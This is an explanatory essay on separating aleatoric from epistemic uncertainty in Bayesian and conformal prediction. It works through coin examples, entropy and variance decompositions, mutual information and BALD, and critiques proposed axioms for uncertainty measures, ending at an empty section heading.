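# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in Bayesian and conformal prediction

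## What are aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and what do Bayesian and conformal methods report?

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies how far to trust a prediction. A forecast may express uncertainty as a probability, such as a chance of rain, or as an interval, such as a price range. Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. The outcome may be noisy, so that even someone with a perfect description of the process could offer only probabilities. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin word for a dice player. The model may also rest on too little data or on wrong assumptions, so its probabilities may themselves be inaccurate. This is epistemic uncertainty, after the Greek word for knowledge.

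Bayesian methods consider many candidate models, weight them by how well they explain the data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Conformal methods use any fitted model to produce a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. A Bayesian method can therefore report a separate figure for each kind of uncertainty, while a conformal method reports only a set whose size reflects both.

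### Two coins

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain the difference with coins in their survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Suppose a gambler knows that one coin is fair and knows nothing about the bias of another. She must state the probability that each coin lands heads on its next toss. For the fair coin, the probability is 1/2. The unknown coin has some chance α of landing heads. If every α between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to her, her prediction is the average of α over that range, which is also 1/2.

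Suppose each coin now lands heads eight times in ten tosses. Her prediction for the fair coin stays at 1/2, because she already knew it was fair. For the unknown coin, Bayes' rule moves the prediction to (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 3/4, and a thousand tosses would let her estimate α to within a few percentage points. She still could not be sure how the next toss would land. The unknown coin therefore involves both kinds of uncertainty. Her uncertainty about its bias is epistemic, because she can reduce it with more tosses, and the uncertainty about the next toss that would remain even if she knew the bias is aleatoric. As an example of purely epistemic uncertainty, Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might also give each answer a probability of 1/2, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

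Let p(y | x) be the true distribution of outcomes y for an input x. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about y that would remain if p(y | x) were known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p(y | x), and more data or a better model can in principle reduce it. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty in the final prediction, before it is split into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and it is the same for both coins before the tosses.

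Whether someone needs to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty depends on the choices they have. A gambler who must bet immediately, and only once, on the next coin toss doesn't need to, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often make this argument for working with a single probability. The argument no longer works if she can decline the bet or pay to toss the coin a few more times first.

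### The line moves with the features and the model class

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk analysis, defines an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if the modeler foresees no such way. This qualifies the word "irreducible" in most definitions of aleatoric uncertainty, because on this view the same uncertainty can be aleatory in one analysis and epistemic in another.

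Hüllermeier and Waegeman show how this happens in a classification problem. Two classes overlap along a single measured feature, so the same reading can occur with either label in the overlap, and more examples with only that feature will never resolve the ambiguity. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely, which shows that the apparent noise came from leaving that feature out. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Extra features therefore tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

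Epistemic uncertainty also depends on the range of models considered. In another of their examples, the positive cases fill a rectangle whose position the learning algorithm must infer from labeled points. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the data agree on the labels of two new points and disagree only about a third point. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, those that fit the same data disagree about all three. Low epistemic uncertainty can thus come from strong assumptions as easily as from plentiful evidence, and a user can't tell which from the number alone.

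Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty can also be wrong. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering. Wind is random, but engineers calculating its loads on a building estimate its statistics from historical records, so, as Li and colleagues point out, the model of this randomness is itself subject to epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty reported by any classifier or regression model that learns its noise level from data is likewise an estimate.

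### Where epistemic uncertainty comes from

Every model comes with a hypothesis space, the set of all predictive distributions it can produce, one for each setting of its parameters. Imagine fitting the same model over and over, each time on a fresh dataset of the same size and with a fresh random seed. The fits would scatter around some center, and that center need not coincide with the truth. With this picture Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a critique of current epistemic estimates, distinguish five sources:

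- Approximation error is the gap between the true distribution and the best member of the hypothesis space. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has it, however much data there is.
- Estimation bias is the gap between that best member and the center of the imagined fits. Finite data produce it, and so does regularization, a penalty on complicated fits that pulls every one of them in the same direction.
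- Data uncertainty is the scatter that arises because the modeler happened to draw one limited dataset and not another.
- Procedural uncertainty is the scatter from training itself, for example from random starting weights or the order of the examples. It persists even with infinite data.
- Distributional uncertainty arises when the relation between inputs and outcomes differs between training and use.

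Terminology varies between papers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for the gap between the fitted model and the best model in the space, which covers roughly the middle three items of the list and excludes approximation error. They use "model uncertainty" for the gap between that best model and the truth, but other authors use it for all epistemic uncertainty.

Approximation error is tied to misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, illustrate this with a regression problem with heavy-tailed noise, where large deviations are more common than under a bell curve. If the modeler assumes Gaussian noise, even infinite data would lead to the best Gaussian description, which is still the wrong distribution. Authors disagree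 on whether misspecification belongs under epistemic uncertainty. By the definition above it does, since a better model would remove it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for neural networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that for very flexible models, it is safe to assume that the best model in the space is close to the truth, so the main worry is limited data. Kato and colleagues reply that universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can represent any function, but not that training will find the right one, and that the network required may be impractically large. Their heavy-tailed example also suggests that a network that can match any average curve will still describe the noise wrongly if its output has to be Gaussian.

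### What a Bayesian method reports

A Bayesian method begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the parameter settings θ that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive. After the dataset D comes in, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · p(D | θ)

Settings under which the observed data were likely gain weight and the others lose it. A posterior concentrated on a narrow region of settings means that little uncertainty about the parameters remains. To predict the outcome for a new input x, the method averages the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

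p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The result is the posterior predictive distribution, which for both coins is the 1/2 that the gambler announced. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that epistemic uncertainty is "averaged out" at this step. Recovering it requires the separate predictions that each parameter setting makes for x before averaging. Together, the posterior and these predictions form a second-order distribution, a distribution over possible predictive distributions. It puts all its weight on 1/2 for the fair coin and spreads evenly from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin. Bayesian measures of the two uncertainties, whether they use entropy or variance, all summarize this second-order distribution.

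For a modern neural network, the integral runs over millions of weights or more, and nobody can compute it exactly. A common substitute is an ensemble of several models trained for the same task. A deep ensemble consists of copies of one network, each trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout instead uses a single network and switches off random parts of it at prediction time, so that repeated runs give different predictions. Either way, the average prediction stands in for the posterior predictive distribution, and the disagreement among predictions stands in for the posterior's spread. If five members all give a tumor a 0.5 probability of being malignant, the average is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if they give 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, but in this case the predictions differ widely.

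Kato and colleagues describe ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods, but note that the two share a weakness. An ensemble's members normally come from one hypothesis space, so if the truth lies outside it, they may all agree and be wrong. The list of sources also suggests that networks trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, show procedural variability but don't directly show how the fits would vary with a different dataset.

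### What split conformal prediction reports

Conformal prediction starts from a different demand. It asks how often the reported answer should contain the truth, and makes no attempt to describe what the modeler knows. The version in widest use, split conformal prediction, needs a fitted model and a set of labeled examples kept out of training, called the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe in essentially this form, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate:

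1. Fit a model on the training data and choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number saying how poorly a candidate label y fits an input x, with larger meaning worse. For a classifier, one minus the probability the model gives to y will do.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true label.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and let q̂ be the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
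4. For a new input x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the position is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, rounded up to 451. If the 451st smallest score is 0.85, the method returns every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.60 for fox squirrel, 0.25 for gray fox and 0.10 for marten therefore gets a set containing fox squirrel and gray fox. With the same α and fewer than nine calibration examples, the position exceeds n, so the threshold is set to infinity and the method returns every label.

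The same four steps work for numerical outcomes. If the score is the distance |y − f̂(x)| between the outcome and the model's point prediction, the steps yield the interval f̂(x) ± q̂, which has the same width for every input. Dividing that distance by an estimate of the local noise makes the intervals wider where the estimate is high.

The guarantee that comes with this recipe is marginal coverage:

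P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here C(X) is the returned set and Y the true label of a new input X. The guarantee assumes exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite population are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Data that drift over time are generally not exchangeable, and neither is a calibration set from one hospital followed by a patient from another with different equipment.

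The proof assumes that the 500 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, which makes their 501 scores exchangeable too. If no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The true label is in the set exactly when that rank is 451 or lower, which has probability 451/501, or 90.02%. The correction in step 3 is needed because the uncorrected 450th score would give 450/501, slightly under 90%. Without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with many calibration examples it exceeds the target only slightly.

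This argument holds however poor the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets then contain a random selection of labels, large enough to reach the promised coverage but otherwise useless. A Bayesian prediction set, by contrast, can lose its stated coverage when the model is misspecified. Angelopoulos and Bates combine the two approaches by using the negative posterior predictive density as the conformity score. The conformal step then restores the coverage guarantee, but it cannot restore the difference between the two coins, because the averaging has already removed it from the score.

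### Marginal and conditional coverage

The word "marginal" means that the 90% is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the draw of the calibration set. Someone who calibrates once and keeps the threshold gets a fixed coverage rate that may be slightly above or below the target. For independent draws, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this rate varies around the target with a standard deviation that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, the rate is typically between 88% and 92%.

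The average also runs over inputs, and this has larger consequences. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of its people in group A and 10% in group B. A method whose sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B has exactly 90% marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that rules this out by requiring the rate to hold at each individual input x:

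P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

For a few groups fixed in advance, the repair is easy because we can compute a separate threshold from each group's calibration examples. In a calibration set of 500, group B would have about 50 examples, and its threshold would be the 46th smallest of their scores. Each group needs roughly 1/α examples before its prediction sets can exclude anything.

For inputs that vary continuously, no method can give the conditional guarantee for every possible distribution and still be informative. To prove this, Angelopoulos and colleagues take any input x and any label y, and alter the true distribution so that a draw is exactly (x, y) with some tiny probability. A sample of n points will almost never contain this pair, so the method returns nearly the same sets as before. But under the altered distribution y is always the right label at x, so a method with the guarantee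 must include it with probability at least 1 − α. The same argument applies to every other label. For numerical outcomes, the expected length of the interval is therefore infinite, even when the true distribution is smooth and well behaved. The obstacle is purely epistemic, because a finite sample cannot rule out a peculiarity at an input it does not contain. Only assumptions about how p(y | x) changes from one input to the next can exclude it.

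## How do the entropy and variance decompositions split a prediction's uncertainty?

A second-order distribution contains both kinds of uncertainty, but someone deciding whether to trust a prediction usually wants one figure for each. Researchers start with a measure of uncertainty for ordinary distributions, usually entropy for class labels and variance for numerical outcomes. Either measure gives the total uncertainty when applied to the posterior predictive distribution. This total is exactly the average uncertainty of the individual models plus a term for the disagreement among them.

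### The entropy identity

The Shannon entropy of a distribution p over class labels is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the labels and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time 0.47 bits. With K labels the maximum is log₂ K, which occurs when all labels are equally likely.

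For a given input x, let p_θ be the prediction under parameter setting θ, let p̄ be the posterior predictive distribution, and let E_θ stand for averaging over the posterior. The split takes three steps:

1. Start from the total, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y). Since p̄ is the average of the p_θ, this equals −E_θ[Σ p_θ(y) log₂ p̄(y)].
2. Replace log₂ p̄(y) with log₂ p_θ(y) − log₂(p_θ(y)/p̄(y)), which is the same number.
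3. Separate the two parts: H(p̄) = E_θ[H(p_θ)] + E_θ[Σ p_θ(y) log₂(p_θ(y)/p̄(y))].

The first term on the right is the expected conditional entropy. The sum inside the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p_θ from p̄, so the second term is the average divergence of the models' predictions from the mean prediction. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

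It is also the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters. Information theory defines mutual information as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. Here the joint distribution is p(θ | D) · p_θ(y) and the product is p(θ | D) · p̄(y). The posterior cancels in their ratio and leaves p_θ(y)/p̄(y), the ratio in step 3. So

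total entropy = expected conditional entropy + mutual information

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, explain why the two terms are natural candidates for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Fixing one hypothesis essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of its prediction measures aleatoric uncertainty. Because the right hypothesis is unknown, the aleatoric term averages this entropy over the posterior. Mutual information, the epistemic term, is high when reasonably probable hypotheses lead to quite different predictions. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the identity but dispute this interpretation of its terms.

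### The split for an ensemble, in bits

With an ensemble, a plain average over the members replaces the average over the posterior. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. For a binary classifier, the results look like this:

| Members' probabilities for the positive class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
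|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The first three ensembles all predict 0.5, so their total uncertainty is equal. In the first, the two members are fairly confident in opposite outcomes. In the second, both members assign the outcome a probability of 0.5. The third, the five-member tumor ensemble described earlier, falls between these two.

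The divergence formula gives the same epistemic figure for the first row. The member that predicts 0.9 diverges from the average by 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits, and by symmetry so does the other.

One could also compare the members with each other instead of with their average. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that mutual information equals half the average divergence between two independently drawn models, plus a correction for the asymmetry of KL divergence. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, half the average divergence is 0.63 bits and the correction is −0.10, which again gives 0.53. Mutual information can't exceed the total entropy, but the pairwise measure has no upper limit and is infinite if one model assigns zero probability to a label that another assigns a positive probability.

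These calculations use the ensemble members in place of the full posterior. Wimmer and colleagues note that deep ensembles typically have only five to ten members, because each takes a lot of computation to train, and so sample the possible predictions coarsely.

### The variance split for numerical outcomes

For a numerical outcome, suppose that each parameter setting θ predicts a mean μ_θ and a noise variance σ²_θ. The law of total variance gives

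Var(y) = E_θ[σ²_θ] + Var_θ(μ_θ)

For one parameter setting θ, the average of y² is σ²_θ + μ²_θ. Averaging this over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the predictive variance, which is the average noise variance (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the predicted means (the epistemic part).

Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a wall. One predicts 8 meters with a noise variance of 1, and the other predicts 12 meters with a noise variance of 3. The combined prediction is 10 meters. The aleatoric part is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the epistemic part is ((8 − 10)² + (12 − 10)²)/2 = 4, for a total variance of 6 square meters. Taking square roots gives standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.0 meters for the parts and 2.4 meters for the total, so the standard deviations do not add up.

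Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used this split to estimate depth from images. Their network has two outputs for each pixel, a predicted depth and a noise variance σ². Nobody has to label the noise, because the network learns it from the loss function, which for an error e is

e²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but raises the second term, and for a single error e the loss is lowest when σ² = e². Across many similar inputs, the learned variance approaches the average squared error. At prediction time, Kendall and Gal run the network several times with dropout. The average of the σ² outputs is the aleatoric part, and the spread of the depth predictions is the epistemic part.

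The variance and entropy measures can differ on whether there is any epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both predict 10 meters but assume different noise variances, the epistemic variance is zero because the means coincide, but the mutual information is positive because the predicted distributions differ. The measures can also differ on the proportion of uncertainty that is epistemic. With the outcome coded as 0 or 1, the classifiers at 0.9 and 0.1 have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 is epistemic. That is 64% of the variance, compared with 53% of the entropy.

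Entropy is harder to compute for numerical outcomes because it is no longer a sum over labels. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) derive both the entropy and variance decompositions, and estimate entropy from the distances between sampled predictions. They warn that this estimation becomes difficult in high dimensions.

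### From choosing experiments to reporting ignorance

Mutual information entered statistics as a way to choose experiments. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed measuring how much information an experiment provides about unknown parameters when the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." His measure is the entropy of the parameters before the experiment minus their expected entropy afterward. This expected information gain equals the mutual information between parameters and outcome (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, 2023). According to the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's rationale did not come from decision theory, and Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic one in 1979.

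MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). In this setting, now called active learning, labels are expensive and the learner picks which input to have labeled next. MacKay warned that his criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness."

Computing Lindley's measure directly is hard. It requires the entropy of a posterior over many parameters, recomputed for every candidate input and every label it might receive. With 1,000 candidates and two labels, that means 2,000 hypothetical updates. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information:

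H(θ | D) − E_y[H(θ | D, x, y)] = H(p̄) − E_θ[H(p_θ)]

The left side is the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters after learning the label y of input x. The right side is the difference from the ensemble table, and computing it requires only the current posterior and the entropies of predicted labels. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks the input for which different parameter settings give individually confident predictions that disagree most.

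Unlike BALD, maximum entropy sampling selects inputs by total entropy alone. This works for regression with the same noise everywhere, because the expected conditional entropy is constant and doesn't affect the ranking. In classification, it can keep selecting inputs near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions, where another label adds little information. It would rank the first two ensembles in the table equally, while BALD would choose the first.

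Depeweg and colleagues compared mutual information, the epistemic term, with total entropy on three small regression problems. In one, the noise varied with the input and the 750 training points formed three clusters. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between clusters, while total entropy did not distinguish those regions. They then used each criterion to select data for 150 rounds and measured the log-likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better. On this problem, mutual information reached −1.79 and total entropy −1.92. On a simulated system with more complicated noise, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On the third problem they were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06), because total and epistemic uncertainty followed a similar pattern across the inputs. These are toy problems with five repetitions each, but they test the split on data selection, the use that Houlsby and colleagues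 intended for it.

By 2017, researchers were also using the same terms to report where a prediction's uncertainty came from. Depeweg and colleagues used the split to let a user weigh the risk from an unreliable model separately from the risk due to noise. Kendall and Gal reported both uncertainties for every pixel of an image. In their street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty was high at object edges and far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one scene, the model failed to recognize a footpath, and only epistemic uncertainty was higher there.

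Wimmer and colleagues note that active learning uses mutual information to help reduce uncertainty about the parameters, whereas they and others use it to quantify uncertainty about the outcome, which its symmetry permits. Only the ranking of inputs matters for choosing the next label, so doubling every score would select the same input. But a doctor who reads 0.53 bits as the amount of ignorance behind a diagnosis also relies on the size of the score.

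The focus on parameters has a drawback even for choosing data. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues observe that BALD ignores which inputs the model will receive in use, so it may request labels that provide a lot of information about the parameters but little about the predictions anyone needs. They propose measuring the information gained about predictions instead.

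### A correct model with more and more data

If mutual information measures ignorance, it should shrink as data accumulate. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove how fast this happens in the ideal case. For n training examples and K classes, the mutual information at an input x is

I = (1/2n) Σ σ_k²/p_k + smaller terms

Here p_k is the true probability of class k at x, and σ_k²/n approximates the posterior variance of that class's predicted probability. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Doubling the data roughly halves the mutual information once n is large.

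The proof expands the entropy of each model's prediction around the mean prediction. The constant terms cancel and the linear terms average to zero. The quadratic terms leave half the sum over classes of each predicted probability's variance divided by its mean. The rate follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that as the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the true parameters, with variance proportional to 1/n.

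For two classes, the leading term is the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability of one class. The same variance therefore counts about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Jain and Bates find this sensible because uncertain predictions about a nearly certain outcome leave much room for improvement.

For the gambler's unknown coin, the formula reduces to 1/(2n) nats, or 0.72/n bits, whatever the coin's bias. The exact mutual information is 0.28 bits before any toss, 0.057 after eight heads in ten tosses, 0.0070 after 80 heads in 100, and 0.00072 after 800 heads in 1,000. The formula gives 0.072 bits at ten tosses, about a quarter too high, but is almost exact at 1,000.

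Regression behaves the same way. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the textbook case of Bayesian linear regression, where the predictive variance is the noise variance σ² plus a term v for uncertainty about the parameters. As data accumulate, v vanishes and only σ² remains. With a Gaussian posterior and known Gaussian noise, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits, so the variance and entropy measures of epistemic uncertainty shrink together. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that, for a correctly specified model with unlimited data, mutual information goes to zero and the expected conditional entropy, which is the aleatoric estimate, converges to the entropy of the true distribution.

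The theorem of Jain and Bates concerns the exact posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters, and it needs several further assumptions:

- The training examples are independent draws from a distribution that some parameter setting reproduces exactly.
- The data can eventually distinguish that setting from all others, a property called identifiability.
- Predictions change smoothly with the parameters, and the prior gives positive density to the region around the true setting.
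- A technical condition keeps rare, extreme parameter settings from dominating the posterior averages.

Jain and Bates concede that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) goes further, stating that mutual information is a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and likelihood are well specified.

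Losing identifiability is enough to break the one-over-n rule. If two parameter settings make the same predictions for every input the training data can contain but differ at x, no amount of such data can distinguish them, so the mutual information at x need not approach zero. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) reports an experiment on an unidentifiable problem in which the epistemic term at one query point rose from 0.0115 with two examples to 0.0145 with 32.

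## Does mutual information behave like a measure of ignorance?

With a correct model and enough data, mutual information shrinks toward zero, as a measure of ignorance should, but its size before then may not track ignorance. In 2023 Wimmer and colleagues listed properties they thought any measure of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty should have, and checked the entropy measures against the list. They concluded that mutual information reflects conflict among candidate models more than ignorance. Several of their objections hold up, but one of their propositions is false, and two of the properties they ask for contradict each other.

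### The required properties

The list concerns second-order distributions, which for a coin are beliefs about its chance of landing heads. Two of the properties involve changing such a belief. A mean-preserving spread takes the probability on each possible value and spreads it around that value without changing the average, for example by replacing certainty that a coin is fair with even odds on a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. A location shift moves every possible value by the same amount, so the distribution keeps its shape.

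| Property | Do the entropy measures have it? |
|---|---|
| A0: No measure is ever negative | Yes |
| A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the weight is on one distribution | Yes |
| A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when all distributions are equally likely | Total yes, epistemic no |
| A3: A mean-preserving spread does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty | Yes, though Wimmer and colleagues deny it for epistemic |
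| A4: A shift toward equal label probabilities does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty | Total yes, aleatoric not always |
| A5: A location shift leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | No |

A3 also has a strict version, which requires a spread to raise both epistemic and total uncertainty. Total entropy fails it because it depends only on the average prediction, which a spread leaves unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues object to this dependence, which gives the fair coin and the unknown coin the same total of 1 bit. A belief spread evenly over chances from 0.3 to 1 has a total of 0.93 bits, which is lower than the total for certainty that the coin is fair.

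### Four beliefs about a coin

If a gambler thinks every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her total uncertainty about a flip is 1 bit. The average entropy of the candidate coins is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. So almost three quarters of her uncertainty is classed as noise, even though she knows nothing about the coin.

Suppose instead that she knows she has a trick coin, with either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two equally likely. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but neither candidate coin has any entropy, so mutual information is also 1 bit, the highest possible value. This violates A2, because she knows more than before, having ruled out every chance of heads strictly between 0 and 1.

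For A5, Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief spread evenly over [0.3, 0.7] with one spread evenly over [0.45, 0.85]. The intervals are equally wide, but the paper gives their epistemic uncertainty as 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure is too high. Exact integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the shift raises mutual information by only about a tenth. The effect grows as the interval nears 0 or 1, and a belief spread evenly over [0.6, 1] scores 0.068 bits. This happens because the weighting that Jain and Bates derived makes the same variance count for more when the outcome is nearly certain. Wimmer and colleagues add that if location should matter at all, the belief centered on 1/2 should score higher, but it scores lower.

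### A false proposition and a contradiction

Proposition 4 in the paper states that mutual information violates A3. Three facts about entropy show that it does not:

1. A mean-preserving spread leaves the average prediction unchanged, so total entropy stays the same.
2. Entropy is concave, which means that scattering a distribution around its old position lowers the average entropy. The expected conditional entropy therefore falls.
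3. Mutual information is the first quantity minus the second, so it rises.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove the strict inequality slightly differently, using the convexity of KL divergence. Wimmer co-wrote both papers.

The example that accompanies Proposition 4 starts with a belief that gives equal probability to chances of 0.45 and 0.95, and ends with a belief spread evenly from 0 to 1. This is not a mean-preserving spread, because the average chance falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Mutual information also rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, the direction A3 requires. In their conference slides, Wimmer and colleagues present only A2 and A5 as paradoxes. Toure and Stephens (2026) nevertheless cite Proposition 4 in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, and count satisfying A3 as an advantage of their own approximation to mutual information.

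The more serious difficulty is that no measure can satisfy both A2 and strict A3. The unknown coin becomes the trick coin if each candidate with chance c of heads is replaced by a two-headed coin with probability c and a two-tailed coin otherwise. This is a mean-preserving spread, because the average chance of heads for each candidate is still c. Strict A3 therefore requires the trick coin to have higher epistemic uncertainty than the unknown coin, while A2 requires the unknown coin to have the highest of all. If A3 is weakened, a measure can satisfy both only if the two coins tie.

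Every measure that increases with spread violates A2, including variance, so the violation is not specific to entropy. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that A2 is controversial. It assumes that an even spread over all distributions represents complete ignorance, and Wimmer and colleagues themselves report doubts about that assumption in their closing remarks.

### What one outcome would teach

A Bayesian can accept the coin figures, because mutual information measures how much information one more outcome is expected to give about the parameters. A single toss of the trick coin reveals which kind it is, which is a full bit of information. A single toss of the unknown coin only moves the gambler's prediction from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3. Wimmer and colleagues agree that the figures are mathematically correct and meaningful, and object only to calling what they measure ignorance.

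The dispute depends partly on how many outcomes are considered. Tossing the trick coin can give at most 1 bit of information about it, however many times it is tossed. For the unknown coin, the expected information is 0.28 bits from one toss, 0.95 from six, 1.03 from seven and 1.23 from ten, and it grows without limit. Over ten tosses, there is therefore more to learn about the unknown coin than about the trick coin, which is consistent with A2. Mutual information with a single outcome is a sensible score for choosing the next label, but it can badly understate how much remains to be learned.

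The outcome that would be so informative may also be impossible to observe. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs a case in which all the uncertainty is epistemic as measured by mutual information, yet no amount of training data reduces it. The paper concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of data one can collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses decision theory to argue that the popular information-theoretic quantities can be poor estimators of what people use them to estimate.

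### Ignorance inside the aleatoric term

True aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the process that generates the data, so it stays the same as a learner sees more examples, but the expected conditional entropy changes because it is an average over the models the learner still considers possible.

Suppose the unknown coin has two heads, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The expected conditional entropy is 0.72 bits before any toss, 0.36 after ten heads in ten tosses, and 0.07 after 100 heads in 100 tosses. All of this supposedly irreducible uncertainty was ignorance, and the tosses mostly removed it. Yet after the first ten heads, mutual information is only 0.05 bits, so a gambler who treated it as the reducible part of her uncertainty would conclude that more tosses could hardly help her.

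Wimmer and colleagues turn this into a general objection to adding the two parts. They argue that ideal measures of epistemic and total uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two measures have the same maximum, as mutual information and entropy do, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the process is noisy. With more data the difference would rise from zero to the true value, so it is at best a lower bound on the noise. The entropy measures avoid this problem only because mutual information does not start at its maximum, which is the fault A2 was meant to detect.

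Sale and colleagues defend addition by defining the terms through a loss function, a penalty for inaccurate predictions:

- Total uncertainty is the lowest loss the learner can expect from a single prediction, given its current beliefs.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would expect if someone revealed the true distribution before it had to predict.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is the expected benefit of that revelation.

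With these definitions the parts add up by construction, which resolves the objection to the arithmetic. But the definitions also confirm the main criticism, because they explicitly make the aleatoric term the learner's own expectation. A user who reads 0.36 bits as a fact about the two-headed coin is still mistaken.

### Experiments with neural networks

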